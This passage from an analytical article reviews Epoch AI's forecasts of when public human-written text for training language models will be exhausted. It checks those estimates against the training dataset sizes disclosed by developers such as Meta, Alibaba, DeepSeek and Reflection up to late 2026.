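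Other researchers have since adopted the formula. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses it to compare ordinary language models, which predict tokens in order, with diffusion models. It finds that diffusion models get more from scarce data, so the gain from repeating data depends partly on the kind of model.

In a post accompanying the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues attributed the revision to these two findings. Filtered web text made the old stock of about 10 trillion tokens five times as large, and repetition multiplied it by another two to five. Those factors give only 100 to 250 trillion tokens, short of the 300 trillion in the same post. The reason seems to be that Epoch's explanation understates the effect of admitting more web text. By the table's figures, 20% of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, which is ten times the old stock rather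 than five.

### How fast demand grows

On its own, the new estimate of demand would have moved the date earlier. Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 large language models published between 2010 and 2024. They found that dataset size grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year (95% interval 0.27 to 0.48), or about 2.4-fold. The 2022 study had found 0.22 orders of magnitude a year for language. The new projection started from the largest datasets of the time, at around 10 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 had used 15 trillion.

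The median can be checked by hand. Growing from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion takes

t = ln(300/10) / ln 2.4 ≈ 3.9 years

which leads from spring 2024 to early 2028. At the 1.69-fold growth of the 2022 projection, it would have taken about 6.5 years, so the faster growth rate cancelled more than two years of the delay that the larger stock would have brought. With the smallest stock (100 trillion) and the fastest growth in Epoch's ranges, exhaustion comes after about two years. With the largest stock (1,000 trillion) and the slowest growth, it takes more than seven. That roughly reproduces the published interval of 2026 to 2032.

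Epoch also kept the projection based on compute and its rule, D ≈ 1.83 × √C. Epoch estimates that a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would use up the stock. For that run, D is about 410 trillion tokens, which is close to the effective stock after four years of growth.

Epoch produced the final forecast by averaging the probability distributions of the two projections, with equal weight on each. The researchers thought the historical trend was simpler but hard to reconcile with limits on chips, electricity and money. For the compute projection, they reused their 2022 compute forecast, whose median reaches 5 × 10^28 FLOP only in 2030, so that projection alone gives a date of about 2030. The 2028 median of the combined forecast is near the earlier date from the historical projection.

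### Overtraining and undertraining

These dates assume compute-optimal training, but many developers overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more data, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio.

For a fixed amount of compute, training on five times as many tokens per parameter requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much data. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, that brings exhaustion forward by about 11 months and moves Epoch's date to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 requires ten times the data and moves the date to 2025.

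To judge how much developers would overtrain, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a company that divides its compute between training a model and running it for customers. Demand rises with the model's quality and falls with its price. The most profitable amount of overtraining ranges from almost none to a factor of about 100, depending on how strongly customers respond to quality and price. They had no measurements of those responses, so their analysis shows that heavy overtraining could make sense but not how likely it is. They considered a factor of five reasonable.

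Epoch kept compute-optimal training as the main case because it gives the best performance for a given compute budget, and because developers overtrain their largest models less. But the exhaustion date depends on the largest dataset, which can be used to train a fairly small model. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was overtrained by a factor of nearly 100. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, only a little more than DeepMind used for Gopher. The main forecast may therefore give too late a date, even if Epoch is right about the stock of text and compute.

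Once text has run out, a developer can keep enlarging the model while its dataset stays the same size, which Epoch calls undertraining. This works for a while because part of a model's loss comes from having too few parameters. In compute-optimal training, the parameter and data terms of DeepMind's formula are about equal, so even an infinitely large model could remove only about half of the reducible loss, the part that scaling can affect. Epoch assumes this loss falls roughly as C^(−0.15), where C is training compute, so halving it normally takes about 100 times the compute. That matches Epoch's more detailed calculation, in which undertraining on 300 trillion tokens gives at most the equivalent of two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. Getting there takes two to three orders of magnitude more compute, enough for three to six years of slowing progress before a plateau.

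### Why Epoch expected scaling to continue

The researchers expected developers to overcome the shortage, mainly through synthetic data, other kinds of data and better data efficiency. They ruled out paying people to write more. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Synthetic data is available on a similar scale at much lower cost. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. The evidence on its usefulness was mixed. It had worked well where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and games, but models trained repeatedly on their own output can stop reproducing the full variety of human text. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. In *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster*,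 O'Brien (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had experimented with large amounts of synthetic data. He also thought it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model were to feed it a quadrillion tokens of its own output.

Epoch counted an image, or a second of video, as equivalent to about 30 text tokens, a compromise between estimates of three and several hundred. At that rate, the world's images come to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. The video figure appears to be about a third of what it should be. YouTube's users upload about a trillion seconds of video a year, so ten years of uploads at 30 tokens a second comes to 300 trillion tokens. The paper gives 100 trillion for YouTube before scaling up to include other sites. If video were as useful as text, the correction would add about another year of growth. Private posts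 and messages could add perhaps 2,000 trillion tokens and delay exhaustion by about a year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy, and competing companies control different parts of the data.

The case for data efficiency is based on an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance by 0.4 OOM a year. Under the square-root rule, that reduces the data needed by only 0.2 OOM a year, about half of what developers would need to offset the 0.38 OOM annual growth in demand for data. Epoch did not know how much of the improvement came from using data better.

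None of these estimates shows that the alternatives will be enough, and Villalobos and colleagues acknowledged that their arguments here were mostly qualitative. They were optimistic largely because of incentives. AI companies spent far more on compute than on data, but the researchers expected that to reverse if data became the scarcer input, and expected some of the new money to fund techniques that need less human text. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the six, sounded less confident in O'Brien's article, warning of "a serious bottleneck" that would stop developers from scaling up their models efficiently.

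## 2024 to 2026: how the forecasts compare with what developers did

In 2022 Epoch estimated the stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words, or about 12 trillion tokens. Developers were training on that much by the spring of 2024. Epoch AI's table of language models lists DBRX, which the software company Databricks released on 27 March 2024, at 9 trillion words. Three weeks later Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. At the 4-5% annual growth Epoch assumed, the stock would have reached about 9.6 trillion words by then, slightly more than DBRX's training dataset but less than Llama 3's. Llama 3's release in April 2024 fell between the median dates of Epoch's two projections, 2024.1 and 2024.5.

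Epoch's forecast of demand for data was very good. The record training dataset size roughly doubled each year after FLAN, slightly faster than the 1.69-fold annual growth Epoch projected.

Epoch's 2022 study failed to forecast the supply of high-quality text. If that text had run out, the largest datasets could have grown by only 4-5% a year from then on. Instead, Alibaba's training dataset doubled in seven months, from 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 in September 2024 to 36 trillion for Qwen3 in April 2025. Qwen3's dataset is equivalent to 27 trillion words, which is three times Epoch's median estimate of the stock of high-quality text and above the 17 trillion at the top of the estimate's 90% interval.

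Some of the text in Qwen3's dataset falls outside Epoch's definition, because the dataset covers 119 languages and includes text that earlier Qwen models generated. But more than a third of the dataset would have to fall outside the definition for the rest to be within the interval. Filtered web text fits the 2022 definition, which covered any text that had passed a filter for usefulness. Epoch mistakenly inferred the amount of good web text from the supply of books, papers and code.

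### The largest datasets since April 2025

The largest disclosed dataset size has barely grown since Qwen3. The only larger figure is for Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model from the same month that processes images as well as text. Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* cites Meta's figure of about 40 trillion tokens, while Epoch AI's table lists 30 trillion.

Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, a model card from June 2026, gives a total of more than 35 trillion tokens, the largest dataset found in a developer's own documents from that year. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion for the larger of its two models. *Motif 3* and the *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the AI company Reflection, were both published later in 2026 and give smaller totals.

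| Model | Date | Training tokens, trillions | Multiple of the 2022 high-quality stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | March 2024 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 30 or 40, including images | 2.5 or 3.3 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | 2.8 |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | more than 35 | 2.9 |
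| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Beam | November 2026 | 23.8, of which 13.7 unique | 2.0 |

Small differences between these totals mean little, because tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens, vary in how much text they fit into each token. Motif 3's tokenizer fits more than most. The model's developers estimate that their 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with the other tokenizers they tested. That difference is larger than the one between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.

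Individual developers have continued to use more data. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), published nine months before LongCat-2.0, put the training data for Meituan's previous large model at more than 20 trillion tokens. DeepSeek increased its training data from 15 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 33 trillion. But these companies were only catching up with the record. Epoch's 2024 projection was 24 trillion tokens for April 2025 and 97 trillion for November 2026. Developers were ahead of that projection in 2025 and are now about a year behind it.

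Published dataset sizes may be a poor guide to the largest training runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose theirs, and the companies that do have less compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Applied to only those active parameters, the usual formula gives about 10^25 FLOP of training compute for each model. Meta used nearly four times as much for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. A developer with more compute would normally want more data too, so the largest undisclosed datasets could be well above 40 trillion tokens.

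Epoch's effective stock of 300 trillion tokens is more than eight times the size of Qwen3's dataset, which has 36 trillion. Without Epoch's allowance for training on the same text more than once, the stock is about 100 trillion tokens, less than three times the size of Qwen3's dataset. If datasets started growing again from 36 trillion tokens in late 2026, they would reach 300 trillion in spring 2029 at the 2024 projection's rate of 2.4-fold a year, or at the end of 2030 at the 2022 projection's rate of 1.69-fold a year.

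Epoch AI's table contains one far larger entry, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. OpenAI has not published the size of that dataset, and Epoch appears to have inferred it from the training compute. Dividing the table's compute figure of 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP by six and by the model's 5.1 billion active parameters gives 160 trillion tokens. The table lists only 23 trillion for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model released on the same day, and OpenAI is unlikely to have used six times as much text for the larger model.

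The 150 trillion figure was inferred from compute, so it includes repeated text each time the model processes it, which Epoch's definition of dataset size does not. It may also include text that the model generated during later stages of training. It is therefore best to leave the figure out of comparisons with the stock of text.

### Four growth rates

Epoch has published four estimates of how fast language datasets grow. The latest is in *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. The table below shows the hand calculation for the 2024 forecast repeated at each rate, from 10 trillion tokens in spring 2024 to 300 trillion.

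| Source of the rate | Models and period | Growth a year | Years to 300 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 study and projection | 79 notable language systems, 1990 to 2022 | 1.69-fold | 6.5 | late 2030 |
| 2024 paper | About 80 large language models, 2010 to 2024 | 2.4-fold | 3.9 | early 2028 |
| Epoch AI's page on dataset trends | Language models, in a table covering 2010 to August 2025 | 3.7-fold | 2.6 | end of 2026 |
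| *AI in 2030* | Frontier language models, to 2025 | 2.7-fold | 3.4 | autumn 2027 |

Changing the growth rate moves the date when text runs out by about four years if the starting point and stock of text stay the same. That is two-thirds of the width of Epoch's published 80% interval.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The first sample ended before developers followed DeepMind's advice to train on much more data, while the other three include the rapid growth of 2023 and 2024. The mix of models matters at least as much. Epoch AI's table includes the small benchmark models of 2016 to 2020, but from 2023 onwards only two of its entries are below 100 billion. As small models drop out, the average rises faster than the largest dataset, which probably explains much of the 3.7-fold rate. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch looked only at frontier models and got a lower figure.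 It described OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, as the start of a lasting shift to large general-purpose datasets.

The table also lists DBRX in words but Llama 3 and Qwen3 in tokens, which exaggerates recent growth by up to a third in total. Over 15 years, this adds little to the annual growth rate.

The size of the largest dataset, which determines the exhaustion date, has grown more slowly than three of these four rates suggest. Google's translation system had 390 billion words in September 2016, and Qwen3 had the equivalent of 27 trillion in April 2025. That is growth of 1.64-fold a year, almost the same as the rate in the 2022 study. From FLAN in 2021 to Qwen3, growth was 2.1-fold a year. Qwen3 still holds the record for text in late 2026, so growth since Llama 3 in April 2024 has been only 1.4-fold a year. At 3.7-fold a year, the largest dataset would be reaching 300 trillion tokens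 about now, but no disclosed dataset is close to that size.

### Later estimates of the supply

Two months after the 2024 paper, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered four possible limits: electricity, chips, data and the minimum time a model needs to process each batch of data. It estimated that data would allow training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, and expected electricity to become a constraint first, then chips.

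For text alone, Epoch started from 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web, about 30 times the largest known dataset at the time. Under compute-optimal training, a developer with 30 times the data would want 30 times the parameters, and therefore 900 times the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, reaching that level takes about five years, which puts the "data wall" in 2029. Epoch described the 500 trillion as the amount after removing duplicates, although its June estimate was a raw count.

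Adding other kinds of data gave a much larger supply, equivalent to between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. Epoch estimated that the internet held about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It counted each image or second as 22 tokens, which makes about 400 trillion, while audio added at most 100 trillion. For the top of the range, Epoch used favourable values throughout, assuming that 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video would double by 2030, that 80% would be discarded as low quality, and that models would train on the rest ten times. That gives about 20 quadrillion, but only if a token of video is as useful for training as a token of text, which nobody had shown.

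Epoch left synthetic data out of that range but estimated how much compute it might take. A developer might want to train a model with ten times the compute of its best existing one, using text that the existing model writes. Earlier work by Epoch suggested that making a model reason step by step improves its output about as much as ten times the training compute would, but takes about ten times as much compute to run. If so, generating the dataset would take about as much compute as training the new model on it, doubling the total. Epoch called the calculation very speculative, since no developer had yet shown the method working at scale in the main training of a frontier model.

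In a January 2025 interview, Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, said the "cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training". He said this had happened "basically last year" but gave no figures (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*).

The public record doesn't support Musk's claim. The largest disclosed dataset at the end of 2024 was Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens, about a fifth of the usable text in Epoch's 2024 estimate, even without counting repeated training on the same text. Four months later Alibaba had doubled the size of its dataset. Musk's claim is closer to the truth if it refers only to the best sources. By then developers had passed Epoch's 2022 estimate of high-quality text, and they may well have used most of the books, papers and code they could get.

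Rogelberg gave Epoch's forecast as 2028 to 2032, although Epoch's interval began in 2026. Rogelberg also described how the supply could shrink as websites restrict access. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project led from MIT, examined 14,000 web domains that supply training data and found that many were doing this. For some datasets, the restrictions affected 45% of the sources. Epoch assumed that the stock of text would stay level or grow, so restrictions on that scale would bring its exhaustion date forward.

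In its September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, Epoch estimated the stock of public human text at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. It concluded that frontier training runs could use all of it before 2030, especially if developers overtrain their models. But it did not expect data as a whole to run out by then, because images, video and synthetic data could make up the difference. Google DeepMind, which commissioned the report, builds frontier models and has an interest in the conclusion that scaling can continue, but Epoch had reached much the same view before the commission.

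Developers had a new method, reasoning training, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successful attempts. Epoch cited DeepSeek R1, whose reasoning training used an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems. The model generated trillions of tokens while working on them, at least 10,000 for each human-made token. Epoch therefore thought that growth in human-written datasets might slow even as compute kept growing. It was less sure how far the method would extend beyond subjects such as mathematics and programming, since a model can generate only the kinds of text it has already learned to produce.

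Epoch does not seem to have published a newer estimate of the stock of text. Its web page *AI scaling*, which collects its work on the subject, lists nine publications from April to November 2026, on chips, data centres, spending, inference and robot production. None estimates how much text is left.

### How developers stretch the text they have

Reflection's report on Beam describes in unusual detail what the developer found scarce. Reflection pretrained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were unique, so the model processed each unique token 1.73 times on average. This average varied greatly between kinds of text.

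| Kind of text | Unique tokens, trillions | Training tokens, trillions | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 5.5 | 8.3 | 1.51 |
| Web text in other languages | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.71 |
| Code | 3.6 | 8.4 | 2.32 |
| Science and mathematics | 2.7 | 5.7 | 2.11 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.77 |

Reflection repeated its code more than twice while leaving more than a quarter of its non-English web text unused, so it was short only of particular kinds of text. Its unique code is equivalent to 2.7 trillion words, within the range of 0.32 to 4.2 trillion that Epoch estimated for public code in 2022. Epoch's estimate for code has held up better than its estimate for the total.

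Repetition at this level should do very little harm. By the 2023 formula for the value of repeated text, 1.73 passes over Beam's 13.7 trillion unique tokens are worth about as much as 23.5 trillion new tokens, only 1% less than if all the text had been new. But the formula treats all text alike, and Reflection repeated some sources many more times than the average. To see the effect in advance, the team gave its small test models less data, in proportion to their shorter training runs, so that they repeated each source about as often as Beam would. The report doesn't isolate the effect of repetition on Beam itself. Tramel quotes another developer, the Allen Institute for AI, as saying it trained OLMo 2 32B for 1.5 passes, on up to 6 trillion tokens.

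The choice of filter also changes how much text counts as usable. Reflection began with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact duplicates. It then sorted the pages by subject and filtered each subject separately. Standard filters mistake much technical writing for junk, and would have removed 80-88% of the tokens in its final web collections on science, code and mathematics. Keeping that text added 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of all its unique text. *GLM-5* (2026) similarly describes a classifier trained to find useful knowledge in web pages of middling to low quality. It also reports a 28% increase in unique code, partly from newer copies of public repositories.

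Moonshot has trained its models on images as well as text. It trained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens of text, using an optimizer chosen partly because it helps the model learn more from each token. Moonshot then built Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text, according to the K2.5 report quoted in Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. The total is roughly 30 trillion tokens, close to the size of the largest text datasets.

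Developers reject some machine-written text. DeepSeek filtered mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data for V4 to reduce the risk of model collapse, the loss of variety that can come from training on machine-written text. As such pages spread, a growing share of new web text may be useless for training, and Epoch's forecasts don't account for this.

Developers generate synthetic data most heavily after pretraining. Reflection pretrained Beam in just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia chips. It then ran reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning training, for another four weeks on about 10,500 chips of the same type, which took at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pretraining. The model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks, and its scores were still rising as Reflection added compute. None of the text it produced counts towards the 23.8 trillion tokens, so the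 usual figures for dataset size can now leave out the stage that uses most of a model's training compute.
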